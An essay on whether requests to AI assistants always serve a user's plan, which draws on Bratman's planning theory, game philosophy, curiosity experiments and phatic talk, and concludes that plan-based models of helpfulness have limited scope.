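# Do requests to AI assistants always belong to a plan?

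## What does it mean to treat a request as part of a plan?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. People rarely state everything that bears on a good answer, so designers of assistants need some view of what a request is and what would count as meeting it. One view treats each request as a step in something larger that the user is doing, and judges the answer by how much it helps with that larger activity. This view draws on the planning theory of intention, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On this theory, intentions are parts of larger, partial plans that guide a person's later reasoning and coordinate their actions over time. The objection to applying the theory to assistants is that people often use them out of curiosity, for fun or for company, with no further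 aim, and an assistant that looks for a plan behind such a request will invent one.

Consider four messages that might arrive in a single afternoon:

- "Convert this recipe to grams for twelve, dinner is Saturday"
- "How long can an octopus survive out of water?"
- "Write a poem about my toaster as a sea captain"
- "Tell me about moving to Portugal"

Dinner on Saturday is a plan, and the conversion to grams is a step in it. The octopus question looks like curiosity and the poem like play. The message about Portugal could come from someone with a signed job offer in Lisbon, or from someone who has just seen a poster at a bus stop. These are guesses. Someone whose aquarium has cracked might ask the octopus question in the same words, and the poem might be for a colleague's retirement card. Whether a request belongs to a plan depends on the sender's state of mind, and the wording is only evidence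 of that. A request is *planful* when the user makes it as a step towards something further that they intend, and *unplanful* when they make it intentionally but not as such a step. Both definitions depend on the meaning of "intend", which Bratman's work helps to explain.

### Intentions as parts of plans

Philosophers have often explained intention by starting from action. When a man raises his arm to signal for a cab, his intention may seem to consist only of his desire for a cab, his belief that raising his arm will get him one, and the link between these and the movement. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, starts instead from intentions for the future, such as a traveller's intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He asks why people form such intentions instead of waiting to decide when the time comes, and he gives two reasons. People often have too little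 time to deliberate at the moment of action, so it helps to settle some things early. They also need to coordinate with others, such as the spouse who will be waiting at the airport, and with themselves at other times.

Intentions play this role as parts of plans. A *plan* is a structure of intentions, some of them means to others or parts of others, which a person is committed to filling in and carrying out. Plans are nearly always partial. The traveller has settled on the Sunday flight but not on when to leave the hotel. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988), which adapts the theory into a design for artificial agents, gives the example of someone who decides to buy a book but leaves the route to the shop and the choice of credit card for later. The person settles on the end first and fills in the means as the time approaches. Knowing how to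 do something is not enough to have a plan to do it. The 1988 design stores the procedures an agent knows about separately from the plans it has adopted, and the same distinction applies to people, who can own many recipes without planning to cook any of them.

An intention that someone already has shapes their further thinking in three ways. First, it poses problems about means. A traveller who intends to take the Sunday flight needs to work out how to reach the airport, and never doing so would be what Bratman calls means-end incoherence. Second, it rules out incompatible options, acting as what Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility". The traveller plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon, so they exclude the afternoon limousine to the airport without weighing it, and compare the convenience and cost only of a cab or a bus after the meeting. Third, an intention resists reconsideration.

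Resistance to reconsideration is the least obvious of these roles. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. If they reconsidered, they might reasonably go to the concert instead. But reconsidering takes time, and they may have arranged other things around the theatre, so switching may not be worth the trouble. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on a prior intention even when reconsidering would reasonably have overturned it, provided that the habit of not reconsidering in such cases serves the person well in the long run. However, someone who learns, for example, that they cannot do what they intended has to reconsider.

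(In 1988 Bratman and colleagues list a different third role. A plan also supplies beliefs to reason from, so that a person who plans to attend a meeting can take it for granted that they will be there. Stability appears separately, as something plans need if they are to limit deliberation at all.)

Philosophers disagree about how binding these demands are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports that some call the requirements of consistency and coherence a myth, and think they amount only to the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. Designers of assistants probably don't need to settle this, because what matters for their work is that people do plan in roughly this way and are worse off when a helper ignores it. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* takes a similar position on whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, holding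 that the answer matters little to someone building an artificial agent as long as intentions have a distinct job in the design.

### Desire, goal, intention and plan

Suppose that the recipe message came from a woman named Marta. In March she wanted to see her old colleagues again, and also to spend every free Saturday at the coast. These desires conflicted, but there was nothing wrong with her having both. Bratman (1984) makes the same point in *Two Faces of Intention* about wanting to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. Marta could also want the reunion without wanting to write to twelve people to arrange it, because desiring an end doesn't require desiring the means (Bratman, 2016).

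Then she began trying to bring it about by asking who was in town and suggesting a few dates. She now had a *goal*, a state or result that a person is trying to bring about, but not yet a plan for it, because she hadn't settled on a day or decided whether it would be a dinner. When she decided on dinner at her flat this Saturday, she formed an intention, which ruled out going to the coast that weekend. Her plan is the whole structure around that decision: the dinner, the lasagne as part of it, a trip to the shops on Friday as a means to the lasagne, and the converted recipe as a means to the shopping. Some details are still undecided. Cariani, who uses the example of a weekend of family meals, remarks that a cook can intend to buy cheese without planning to buy a particular amount.

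Bratman argues that goals and intentions are different. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, because each is hard to hit and there is a reward for either. If trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, the player would be irrational to have two intentions they know are incompatible. Since the player is not irrational, a person can aim at something without intending it in the sense that belongs to plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hugh McCann objects that this view requires too many intention-like states. He may be right, but a helper still needs the distinction, because Marta had no use for a shopping list in early spring.

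### Serving the plan

The idea that helping someone involves working out their plan is older than Bratman's book. Perrault, Allen and Cohen presented it in 1978 in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, with the example of an information clerk at a railway station. A passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk replies, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The passenger did not ask about the gate, but the clerk assumed that the passenger meant to board the train and saw that not knowing where to go would be an obstacle. In another example, someone asks for the nearest service station and is told that it is closed. "Two blocks east" would have answered the question but misled a driver who needed fuel.

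Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, explain such replies by arguing that an essential part of cooperation is adopting another agent's goal and then trying to achieve it. A shop clerk who answers "Where are the steaks?" with "How many do you want?" has adopted the customer's goal of getting steaks and is trying to achieve it, even though the customer may have been happy to fetch them alone.

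Combining this account of help with Bratman's account of plans gives a planning model of assistance, in which the assistant finds the plan behind a request and serves that plan. Each role of an intention then gives the assistant something to do. Marta needs a means of carrying out her plan, so the assistant gives her the quantities in grams. It may also solve a problem she hasn't noticed, since a lasagne for twelve probably won't fit in one dish and the baking time may change. Her plan also rules out some suggestions. If today is Friday, a better sauce that has to rest for two days is no use to her. And because she has already decided to cook, the assistant shouldn't suggest taking everyone to a restaurant. The model is appealing because most cooks would prefer this fuller answer to a bare column of converted figures, even though the figures alone would have met the request as worded.

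The two accounts don't match perfectly. Perrault and Allen explicitly identify "want" with "intend", which erases Bratman's distinction between them. *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*, a later paper, comes closer to Bratman by analysing having a plan as having a particular configuration of beliefs and intentions. On that analysis, a helper who attributes a plan to someone makes a claim about their mind, and a fit between the request and some known procedure isn't enough to justify it. For example, asking how long an octopus can survive out of water would be a sensible early step in transporting one, but a person who asks this may not intend to transport an octopus.

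The plan behind a request could be the user's alone or one the user shares with the assistant. In Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, two people who share an intention to travel to Boston each intend the joint trip, partly by way of the other's intention, so if one of them needs help with the luggage, the other is under rational pressure to give it. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies Bratman's theory to legal liability for what AI agents do. The planning model of assistance requires less than a shared intention. The user's plan only has to set the standard for the answer, whatever is or isn't going on inside the assistant.

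A more serious limitation is the railway station setting. Perrault and colleagues considered only dialogues in which two parties cooperate on a single high-level goal, and they let the clerk assume that every passenger wants either to board a train or to meet one. The clerk will seldom go wrong, because there are only two candidate plans and the setting makes both likely. Assistants still help the way the clerk does, but general-purpose ones lack the setting that made this safe. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *How Systems Treat Intent* that older systems could match what a user did against a fixed stock of plans or actions, whereas current ones often have no such list.

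### The objection

As an argument, the objection has four premises:

1. The planning model reads every request as a step in a plan.
2. Many requests are not steps in a plan.
3. Reading those requests as steps in a plan supplies goals that the user lacks.
4. Supplied goals make the help worse.

If all four are true, an assistant built on the model will give worse help with a large class of requests than it could have.

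Some current research takes a view close to premise 1. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) and *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) both use a language model to analyse conversations between people and assistants, and include the same sentence in its instructions: "The user has a goal, and the assistant helps them achieve it." In *Intent Signal Theory*, Peng (2026) assumes that the user already has a "latent goal state" before writing any prompt, and measures the answer against it. In Peng's example, a user asks for a competitive analysis of a product and gets a polished one about the consumer market, but had business clients in mind all along.

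None of this amounts to premise 1 as it stands. A goal is not yet a plan, and Peng's latent goal could be just a funny poem about a toaster, which goes no further than the request itself. Peng also presents the assumption as a modelling commitment for single exchanges, open to testing. The instructions in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* even ask what functions a user's requests serve beyond achieving the goal, such as probing the AI's capabilities. These works do all assume that the user has a goal at the start. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) concedes that in practice users may lack any initial direction, which could well be true of whoever wrote about Portugal.

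Evidence from existing designs supports this. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems, using Bratman's contrast between desire and intention as one of their categories, and found that the systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. Such a system treats a daydream about Lisbon the same as a decision to move there. The sample covers tools for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, but not systems that only help people understand something, so the finding is more relevant to the toaster poem than to the octopus.

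Premise 2 is partly about how people use assistants and partly about what counts as a step in a plan. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), a classification of what people ask of AI systems, mentions "chatty conversations without instrumental task goals". Such requests therefore occur, but the word "many" in the premise needs figures to support it.

Premise 3 describes a kind of *goal imputation*, which means attributing to a user, rightly or wrongly, a further goal the user has not stated. The railway clerk routinely imputes goals and is nearly always right. Premise 3 concerns requests with no further goal, and for these it nearly follows from premises 1 and 2. A planning theorist can object that there is always some goal, even if it is only to find something out or have a laugh. That objection matters only if such a slight goal could help an assistant decide how to answer.

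Premise 4 is an empirical claim that the first three don't guarantee. If the assistant supplies a goal the user doesn't have, the damage depends on how much of the answer is devoted to that goal. Someone who was merely curious about octopuses loses a few seconds reading a closing line about keeping the animal's skin wet, but an answer that gives only emergency instructions and not the figure fails that reader. An assistant also fails a user when it asks about the occasion and audience before it will write anything about a toaster.

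A strong conclusion would be that the planning model is false, so helping people is not a matter of serving their plans and designers should start from something else. A much weaker conclusion would be that the model has a limited range, and that it correctly explains Marta's message but explains little about the sea captain.

The four premises support the weak conclusion much better than the strong one. A single request for a poem, made for no further reason, refutes the claim that every request is a step in a plan, but the theorist can drop "every" and keep the rest. Bratman's own theory doesn't need the word, since he holds that human beings are planning agents whose actions are "normally" part of some organisation over time, which allows exceptions. To reach the strong conclusion, a critic would have to show either that the model misdescribes good help even when the user has a plan, or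 that it cannot work if it covers only some requests. The second option has some plausibility, because an assistant can use a restricted model only if it can tell which requests the model covers. If it mostly can't, a designer who adopts the model for requests about recipes will in practice also be applying it to requests about octopuses.

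## Which requests are made on purpose but belong to no plan?

The objection's second premise is that many requests are not steps in a plan. Whether such requests can exist depends on what it means to do something on purpose. Accidents, such as a television advert waking a voice assistant, don't count because nobody has asked for anything.

A user whose request belongs to no plan might have no goal at all. They might have a goal but no plan for reaching it, as Marta did in March. Or they might have a goal that the answer itself will meet, and no further goal. The difference matters in practice because an assistant can aim at even a very small goal. Leaving aside users who are still working out what they want, the requests most likely to belong to no plan are those people make on impulse, in play, out of idle curiosity or for company.

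### Spontaneous requests

A spontaneous request is one that a user makes without having decided on it earlier. Suppose someone is waiting for a large file to upload and types "Say something in Finnish". They have no Finnish friends and no trip to Finland booked. If a colleague asked why they had typed it, they probably couldn't give a particular reason.

Bratman's theory has room for acts that are done on purpose but belong to no plan. *Two Faces of Intention* rejects the assumption that anyone who intends to do something now must have intended it beforehand. In a footnote, Bratman goes further and suggests that if someone unexpectedly throws him a ball, he might catch it intentionally, yet perhaps without an intention to do anything. Blinking at the ball, by contrast, would be a reflex. He wonders whether a general intention to protect himself from flying objects could explain the catch,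 but leaves the question open because answering it would take a fuller theory of how intentions relate to actions.

Premise 2 requires only that the user's intention isn't part of anything larger, so it doesn't need the more radical possibility. Typing four words takes a couple of seconds, and the user surely intends to type them. A planning theorist could reply, as with the flying objects, that the user has a standing intention to fill idle moments. But on Bratman's account, an intention leads a person to look for means, and the idea of asking just came to this user, who wasn't looking for ways to fill a minute.

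In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* points out, she claims that the question can apply even when the person has no reason to give. She allows replies such as "For no particular reason" and "I was just doodling", which she compares to answering "None" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket.

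O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison fails. "None" answers a question about how much money someone has, because zero is an amount. But someone who asks "Why are you raising your hand?" assumes that there is a reason, and "No reason" corrects that assumption, much as "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects the assumption in "Why did you steal the tarts?" O'Brien concludes that reason-seeking questions don't apply to every intentional action, and so can't be what distinguishes intentional actions from the rest.

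Premise 2 doesn't depend on who is right, since Anscombe and O'Brien agree that people sometimes do things intentionally for no reason. O'Brien's example is someone idly drumming their fingers on a table. The premise doesn't even require acting for no reason, because O'Brien counts desires and social rules as reasons, along with aims. A user who says "I felt like it" has therefore given a reason for asking without mentioning any further intention.

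O'Brien also explains why such cases seem odd. Adults have complex capacities and live among other people, so they usually act only when they see something in favor of the action, and asking for their reasons is usually appropriate. If that is right, an assistant that expects a reason behind a request will only occasionally be wrong, which may be why designers don't notice the problem.

A spontaneous request can still belong to a plan, because it depends on whether the user intends anything further when they ask, not on how long they have intended it. Leferman (2025), in *What makes an intentional action spontaneous?*, gives the example of a passer-by who rushes over to someone who is collapsing, and argues that the act is spontaneous because it is immediate, not because the decision was quick. Suppose the passer-by shouts at a phone, "How do I do chest compressions?" They had no plan a minute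 ago, but they now intend to keep a stranger alive, and the request is a step towards that, so it belongs to a plan.

### Play

A playful request invites the assistant into a game or make-believe, such as "Think of an animal and I'll try to guess it in twenty questions." The user's goal is to identify the animal, but an assistant that replied "It's a pangolin" would achieve that goal at once and end the game.

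The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why in his 1978 account of games. His short definition is that playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A marathon runner, for example, is trying to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there. In his longer definition, the player aims at a result that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball passing through a hoop. The player also accepts rules that forbid the more efficient ways of getting that result, though someone who wanted only the result could use a ladder. Finally, the player accepts both the aim and the rules for the sake of the activity they make possible.

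Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, builds on this by separating two reasons for playing. In *achievement play*, a person plays because they value winning or something it brings, such as prize money. In *striving play*, a person takes up an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. As evidence that striving play exists, Nguyen describes his racquetball games with his wife, which are evenly matched and exciting. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he should accept if he valued winning, but he thinks it would be reasonable to refuse because the lessons would spoil the games. He also cites what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which players have to try hard to stay upright although the best part is when everyone falls over.

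Requests made in play are the most useful kind to a critic who wants to show that the planning model is false, and not just limited in range. The other kinds are a problem for the model because they have no plan to serve. In striving play, the user does have a goal, and often a plan for reaching it, but a helper who gets them there faster makes things worse.

The planning theorist can try building the rules into the goal. On this view, the user intends to identify the animal by asking no more than twenty questions, and the pangolin answer doesn't achieve that. This works for the guessing game but not for the racquetball lessons, which broke no rule and would have brought more wins. To explain why Nguyen could refuse them, the theorist has to appeal to the purpose of having good games rather than the goal of winning.

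Nguyen accepts that purpose explains why people sit down to play, but he denies that it can guide them once they have started. If players kept in mind that they wanted to win only for the sake of the struggle, they would put off winning any game without a time limit whenever they got close. A friend's ten-year-old son did something like this at Monopoly. Whenever his father was about to lose, the boy offered him free cash so that he could keep bankrupting him. Mature players instead treat winning as if it mattered for its own sake, then drop that goal when the game ends. Nguyen calls such goals *disposable ends*, and describes people who sweat over a pile of green tokens all evening and then scoop them into a plastic bag.

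The difficulty for the model is real but fairly narrow. A helper can respect a striving player's goal without racing towards it, as anyone does who gives a hint for a crossword clue and withholds the answer. To do so the helper has to know that the person is playing, which the goal alone won't reveal. "What's a seven-letter word for a scaly anteater that starts with P?" might come from someone who is enjoying a puzzle or from someone who can't remember the name. (It takes eight letters to spell pangolin, so either of them may have miscounted.)

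Play can also contain plans and be part of them. A chess player who asks an assistant whether it is legal to castle out of check is trying to save the game, so the request is part of a plan even if the game itself has no further purpose. The whole game can also have a purpose outside it. Nguyen took up racquetball partly for health, and he insists that striving play is compatible with wanting something from the struggle, as people do when they run marathons to stay fit. Someone who plays twenty questions in Spanish every morning to prepare for an oral exam is a striving player with a plan. A game belongs to no plan if the player intends nothing beyond it, but in many games the player does.

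The poem about the toaster as a sea captain is a different kind of play. Suits thought his definition covered all games, but critics pointed to role-playing games that seem to involve no obstacles. Nguyen agrees with the critics and treats make-believe as a separate form of play. The person who wants the poem isn't struggling towards anything, so a quick answer doesn't spoil anything. They want to read the poem, and reading it gives them what they asked for.

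### Idle curiosity

Idle curiosity is wanting to know something without having a use for it in mind. The question about how long an octopus can survive out of water is a typical case if the person asking has no octopus. Psychologists have tested whether people always have some use in mind by offering them information they cannot use, which the researchers call non-instrumental, and charging them for it.

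In *Metacognition of curiosity*, Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023) ran five versions of an online card game with 243 people in all. A card lay face down for five seconds, and a heart won the player 50 or 100 points. Players could press a button to see the card early, losing 0, 10 or 20 points depending on the round. Looking early changed neither the card nor the length of the round. In three of the versions, the card turned over at the end anyway, so players who gave up points saw it at most five seconds sooner. In the other two, players who didn't look early never saw the card, though they did see their total after each block of rounds.

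Players looked early more often than they expected to. Before each block of eight cards, they predicted how often they (or, in one version, someone like them) would press the button, and the predictions were too low by 6.58 percentage points on average. The error persisted as they played more. In a follow-up with 336 people, those who made no prediction looked even more often, so having to predict probably made the others look less. So few people looked when it meant giving up 20 points that the researchers dropped that amount from one version. The average error of 6.58 percentage points comes from rounds in which looking meant giving up 10 points or nothing.

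In *When knowledge hurts* (2023), Bode, Sun and colleagues asked participants to accept pain, rather than give up points, in exchange for information. The 40 participants watched flips of a coin whose two colours were worth different numbers of points. They knew the two amounts but not which colour was worth which. To find out, they could accept about two seconds of heat on the forearm, at a level they had earlier rated as low, moderate or high pain. High pain averaged 45.8°C. The winnings were added to their total whether or not they accepted the heat, and refusing it saved no time. Participants accepted low pain most readily, but they accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials.

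Bode and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have valued the information itself, but accepted brief pain to escape the unpleasantness of not knowing. Some results favour this reading. Participants with higher anxiety scores accepted pain for information more often when the pain was low, and scores on a curiosity questionnaire didn't predict who would accept it. Forty people are too few to settle questions about personality, but if this reading is right, the information was useful because it brought relief. That would make little difference to an assistant, because the way to relieve someone of not knowing is to tell them.

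A bigger weakness here is that the cards and coins determined how many points the players had won, whereas someone asking about an octopus has no points at stake. Kim and colleagues warn that their one artificial game may not represent everyday curiosity. They describe an unpublished 1998 study by George Loewenstein and others that comes closer. After trying to answer some trivia questions, people chose between seeing the correct answers and getting a candy bar. More of them chose the answers than people in a separate group had predicted they would themselves. Together, these experiments make it hard to maintain that people want only information they can use, but they don't show how often people ask assistants for information they have no use for.

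Many curious people also foresee some use for what they learn. If the person asking about the octopus thinks, while typing, that their daughter will love this, the request is a step towards entertaining her only if they intend to entertain her, not if they merely expect to. Bratman illustrates this distinction with a marathon runner who believes that the race will wear down his sneakers but doesn't intend to wear them down. One sign of this is that he works out how to reach the track by nine but not how best to wear down his sneakers. Similarly, if the parent would have asked anyway and looks no further than the figure, they expect to tell their daughter but aren't pursuing it as a goal. If they then ask for a version that a six-year-old would follow, they have begun to look for means, and this second request belongs to a plan even though the first one didn't.

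### Sociable talk

People sometimes send a message just for company, such as "Morning. Raining again here." The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski named this kind of talk *phatic communion* in 1923, and had in mind greetings, gossip and remarks on what everyone present can see. *Malinowski's last word on the anthropological approach to language* explains that he thought the words in such talk serve a social purpose just by being exchanged, and not by conveying their meaning. An assistant that replies to the message about rain with a five-day forecast is giving information the user didn't ask for.

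Malinowski's theory is hard to use in support of premise 2, though, because he gives this talk an aim. He writes that each utterance serves "the direct aim of binding hearer to speaker" (quoted in hellog, 2014, a blog on the history of English). If a remark about the weather is a means of forming a bond, it looks like a step towards something further.

But a remark can have that effect without the speaker intending it. Malinowski was describing what such talk does among people, and the speaker may only want to chat. The blog compares small talk with going for drinks, dating, spending time with family and physical affection. Two friends who meet for a drink do become closer, but few meet for that purpose. They just want to spend time together. Some people do buy drinks with an outcome in mind, and small talk can also be part of a plan, as when a sales representative asks after a client's children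 before every pitch.

Assistants also receive messages that are phatic in a different sense. *The Phatic* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, describes how the linguist Roman Jakobson took over Malinowski's term in 1960 and moved the emphasis from social bonds to making and keeping contact, as people do when they say "Can you hear me?" on a bad line. "Hi, are you there?" might be the start of a chat, or it might be a step in a plan, sent by someone checking that the assistant works before pasting in a tenancy agreement. The assistant doesn't need to know which it is, because it can answer "Yes, hello" in either case.

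### Goals without an end point

The friends having a drink are doing something on purpose, but it is hard to name a result they are working towards. The philosopher Kieran Setiya distinguishes between *telic* and *atelic* activities. Kauppinen's *Against Seizing the Day* quotes a definition of telic activities, which "aim at terminal states, at which they are finished and thus exhausted". Walking home is telic, because the walk is over when you get there. Atelic activities don't aim at such a state. Going for a walk with no destination is atelic, and so is spending time with friends. Setiya told MIT News in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* that nobody could complete spending time with friends as a project. Linguists have a simple test for the difference: you can finish walking home, but you can only stop going for a walk.

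By this test the octopus question is telic, because the user wants the figure and is finished once they have it. So idle curiosity has a goal, but the answer serves no further goal. The Finnish request and the toaster poem are similar, though the Finnish request has about as little of a goal as a request can have, since almost any words of Finnish would do. None of these users has much of a plan either, because asking is the only step.

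Twenty questions is telic, since it ends when the player names the animal or runs out of questions, and the player may have a plan for getting there, such as ruling out mammals first. But the player has taken up that goal for the sake of guessing, an activity that can be stopped but not completed. Setiya remarks that his own projects come with an activity of this kind. While he is writing a book, which he can finish, he is also thinking about philosophy, which he can't. For the striving player, the activity is the reason for having the project. So this user can have both a goal and a plan within the game, and still have no aim beyond playing it.

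The message about the rain is the strongest candidate for a request with no goal at all. The user wants company, which consists in the chatting itself, so they have it for as long as the chat lasts. One can still call company the user's goal, but "goal" then no longer means a state they are trying to bring about, and an assistant can't judge its replies by how much closer they bring the user to it.

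Some telic requests belong to no plan, such as the octopus question, and some atelic requests do belong to one. Kauppinen argues that some activities with no point of completion still have an aim. People look after a friendship or bring up a child for the sake of a good that exists only while they keep it going, and what they do on any one day gets its value from the continuing commitment. He calls such activities *weakly atelic*, to distinguish them from an aimless stroll. Suppose a man asks an assistant every Sunday for a piece of football news to talk over on the phone with his father, who is in a care home. He isn't trying to finish anything, but he has a standing intention to keep his father company, and the news is for a call that is part of doing so. On Bratman's account that intention is a plan. An assistant that took plans to be projects with deadlines would mistake his request for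 idle curiosity.

Most of these requests do have a goal, as a planning theorist could rightly point out. This is consistent with premise 2, because someone who wants to know about octopuses, or to hear some Finnish, wants nothing beyond the answer.

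## Does every request serve some goal after all?

A planning theorist can accept all of these examples and still deny that they count against the model. The theorist can argue that everything people do on purpose has an end, even if the end is only amusement or knowledge. They can also consider the whole session instead of the single message. Someone who sets aside an evening to browse has planned the evening, whatever they type during it. Finally, they can appeal to general policies, since a person whose rule is "I look up what puzzles me" is following it when they ask about octopuses. If these replies together cover every request, premise 2 is false.

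### Ends that fit almost any request

The claim that every deliberate act has an end is much older than the planning theory. Thomas Aquinas defends it in *Man's Ultimate End*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that properly human acts come from reason and will, and that the will always aims at something the person sees as good. He says that a man stroking his beard while thinking hard about something else is not performing a human act in this sense, because reason does not direct the stroking. Excluding such acts barely weakens the claim that every request serves a goal, since hardly anyone types a question about octopuses that absentmindedly.

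Aquinas accepts that play serves no end outside itself, but says it serves the good of the person playing because it is pleasant or restful. He gives the same answer about knowledge sought for its own sake. He adds that a person doesn't need to have the end in mind, just as a traveller doesn't think about the destination at every step. So a user who says "I wasn't thinking of anything further" hasn't refuted the view that every request serves some goal.

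The philosopher Donald Davidson gives a modern version in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and believes that this act is of that kind. The attitude can be a lifelong trait or a passing fancy. When people say they did something "for no reason", Davidson takes them to mean that they had no reason besides wanting to do it. By this standard, even the person who typed "Say something in Finnish" had a reason.

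Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, disagrees. She thinks that if you do something simply because you feel like it, the feeling explains why you did it, but you didn't do it for a reason. If someone says, when pressed, that they did something because it was "fun", she raises the worry that calling this their real reason is "mere stipulation". But she regards whether doodling while on the phone counts as intentional as largely a matter of definition, and a designer of assistants can leave the definition open. Even if every request does have an end such as fun, the theorist still has to show that knowing the end would help anyone answer the request.

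### The charge of emptiness

"To be amused" fits the toaster poem, but it fits a request for a riddle or a fake horoscope just as well. "To find out" fits nearly every question. These are *thin ends*, goals that can be attributed to almost any request and give little guidance on how to answer it. A critic can object that thin ends save the model only by making it uninformative. The model was supposed to explain what makes one answer better than another. It did so at the railway station, where the passenger's plan to board the train explains why it helped to mention the gate. But "to find out" doesn't explain what makes one answer to the octopus question better than another, because it fits the question whether the assistant answers it well or badly.

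An example in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) shows the problem with such attributions. Dennett holds that people predict each other's behaviour by working out what beliefs and desires a person ought to have and expecting them to act accordingly. He asks whether this method also works on the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But anyone making this prediction already knew it would not move, and chose the belief and desire to fit. A theorist who reads a message and then picks an end it would serve will also always succeed, and that success is no evidence that the sender had that end.

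Owens (2017) argues similarly in *Habitual agency* that if the mere possibility of some good were enough to make sense of an act, it is hard to see what behaviour would not make sense. Even eating sawdust would, since some good might come of it.

Davidson largely accepts this criticism. He writes that a reason of this sort gives "minimal information", and that anyone who knows the act was intentional can infer that the person wanted to do it. He and Aquinas were explaining what action is, not how to help someone, so the lack of information is a problem only when someone uses their conclusion to defend a model of good help.

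The theorist could make the end more specific. Perhaps the user wants affectionate mock-heroic verse of about twelve lines, with at least one joke about crumbs. The assistant could use that end to tell good poems from bad ones, but the user probably had nothing so definite in mind. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the reply, "Yes sir. How many?" He argues that having to put desires into words often pushes people into declaring more exact ones than they had, and that they then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they declared. So the user probably does have a thin end, but knowing it would help the assistant little, and the theorist may have made up any end specific enough to help a lot.

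A better defence is that the general claim works as an instruction to keep looking. An engineer who believes that every event has a cause will keep searching for a fault, even though the belief doesn't identify the cause. Similarly, an assistant built to assume that every request serves a goal would probably discover some plans that a more literal assistant would miss. But the engineer's search makes sense because there is a fault to find. If the user wanted the toaster poem only for amusement, any further goal the assistant finds will be one the user doesn't have.

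### A test for attributing a plan

The critic can borrow a standard from Bratman to separate useful attributions from idle ones. In discussing the player with two video games, Bratman considers the worry that there is no real difference between intending to hit a target and merely trying to. He replies that differences in what people intend show up in the roles their intentions play. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned three of these roles into a formal logic for artificial agents. An intention leads the agent to consider how to achieve it, to rule out options that conflict with it, and to keep track of whether its attempt has succeeded, trying again if it hasn't.

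This suggests a working test. A plan is worth attributing to a user only if it would do at least one of these things:

- raise questions about means that the request leaves open
- exclude some answers that the request allows
- persist if the present answer failed, so that the user would look for another way to get what they were after

In each case, the goal is compared with the request by itself. The goal "to find out how long an octopus survives" rules out an answer about squid, but the user's question already does that. Similarly, a user who retypes the question after a garbled reply shows only that they still want the figure.

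If the person asking has a cracked aquarium, saving the octopus clearly counts as a plan. It raises the question of where to put the animal in the meantime, rules out a leisurely essay on how octopuses breathe, and leads the owner to phone someone who keeps octopuses if the assistant doesn't know the figure. If the person is merely curious, the goal of finding out does none of this. They need the figure and perhaps a sentence of explanation, and anyone could tell that from the question alone.

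There are also two cases for the toaster poem. If it is for a colleague's retirement card, it has to fit on the card and mention the colleague, and it should avoid jokes about appliances that have stopped working. If the poem turns out badly, the sender can buy a card with a printed verse instead. If the user only wants to be amused, that goal adds almost nothing to the request. An assistant could even serve the goal while ignoring the request, by sending a good joke about penguins instead of the poem.

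The test is whether a plan is worth attributing to the user, which is different from whether the user has one. Suppose someone asks the octopus question because they are writing a pub quiz. They want the same figure as the curious person, and if the assistant knows it, the quiz makes no difference to the answer. If the assistant doesn't know it, the quiz-writer will be glad of a question about squid instead, but the curious person will not. The test includes persistence because some plans matter only when the first answer fails. A plan that would make no difference even then may still be real, but an assistant can ignore it and be just as helpful.

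### Planned evenings

The reply about sessions is more promising, because an evening of play can be a plan in the full sense. Suppose a nurse keeps Friday from eight until ten free for word games and silly poems with an assistant. To do this, she has to get the children to bed early, and she has turned down a drink with the neighbours. If the first game is dull, she will try another. Her intention plays all the roles Bratman describes.

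At nine o'clock she asks for a poem about her toaster as a sea captain. A plan can contain parts as well as means, so if she asks for the poem as part of her evening, the request belongs to a plan. The theorist is right about this case, so we have to reject premise 2.

The plan also gives the assistant some guidance by setting how long and how light the evening should be. That rules out a twelve-canto epic, a game that would last until midnight, and a reminder about the tax return she mentioned on Tuesday. But it doesn't settle whether the captain goes down with the ship or defeats a mutiny of teaspoons, because any number of short, light poems would suit the plan equally well.

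Bratman explains how someone can act on a plan without having planned everything they do. A basketball player who intends to take a jump shot will have to stop on his left foot. If he is skilled, he may do so intentionally without also having an intention to stop that way, because his plans are only as detailed as his skills require. The toaster is even further from the nurse's plan, since her evening would have gone just as well with a poem about a kettle, while the player has to stop on that foot to take the shot.

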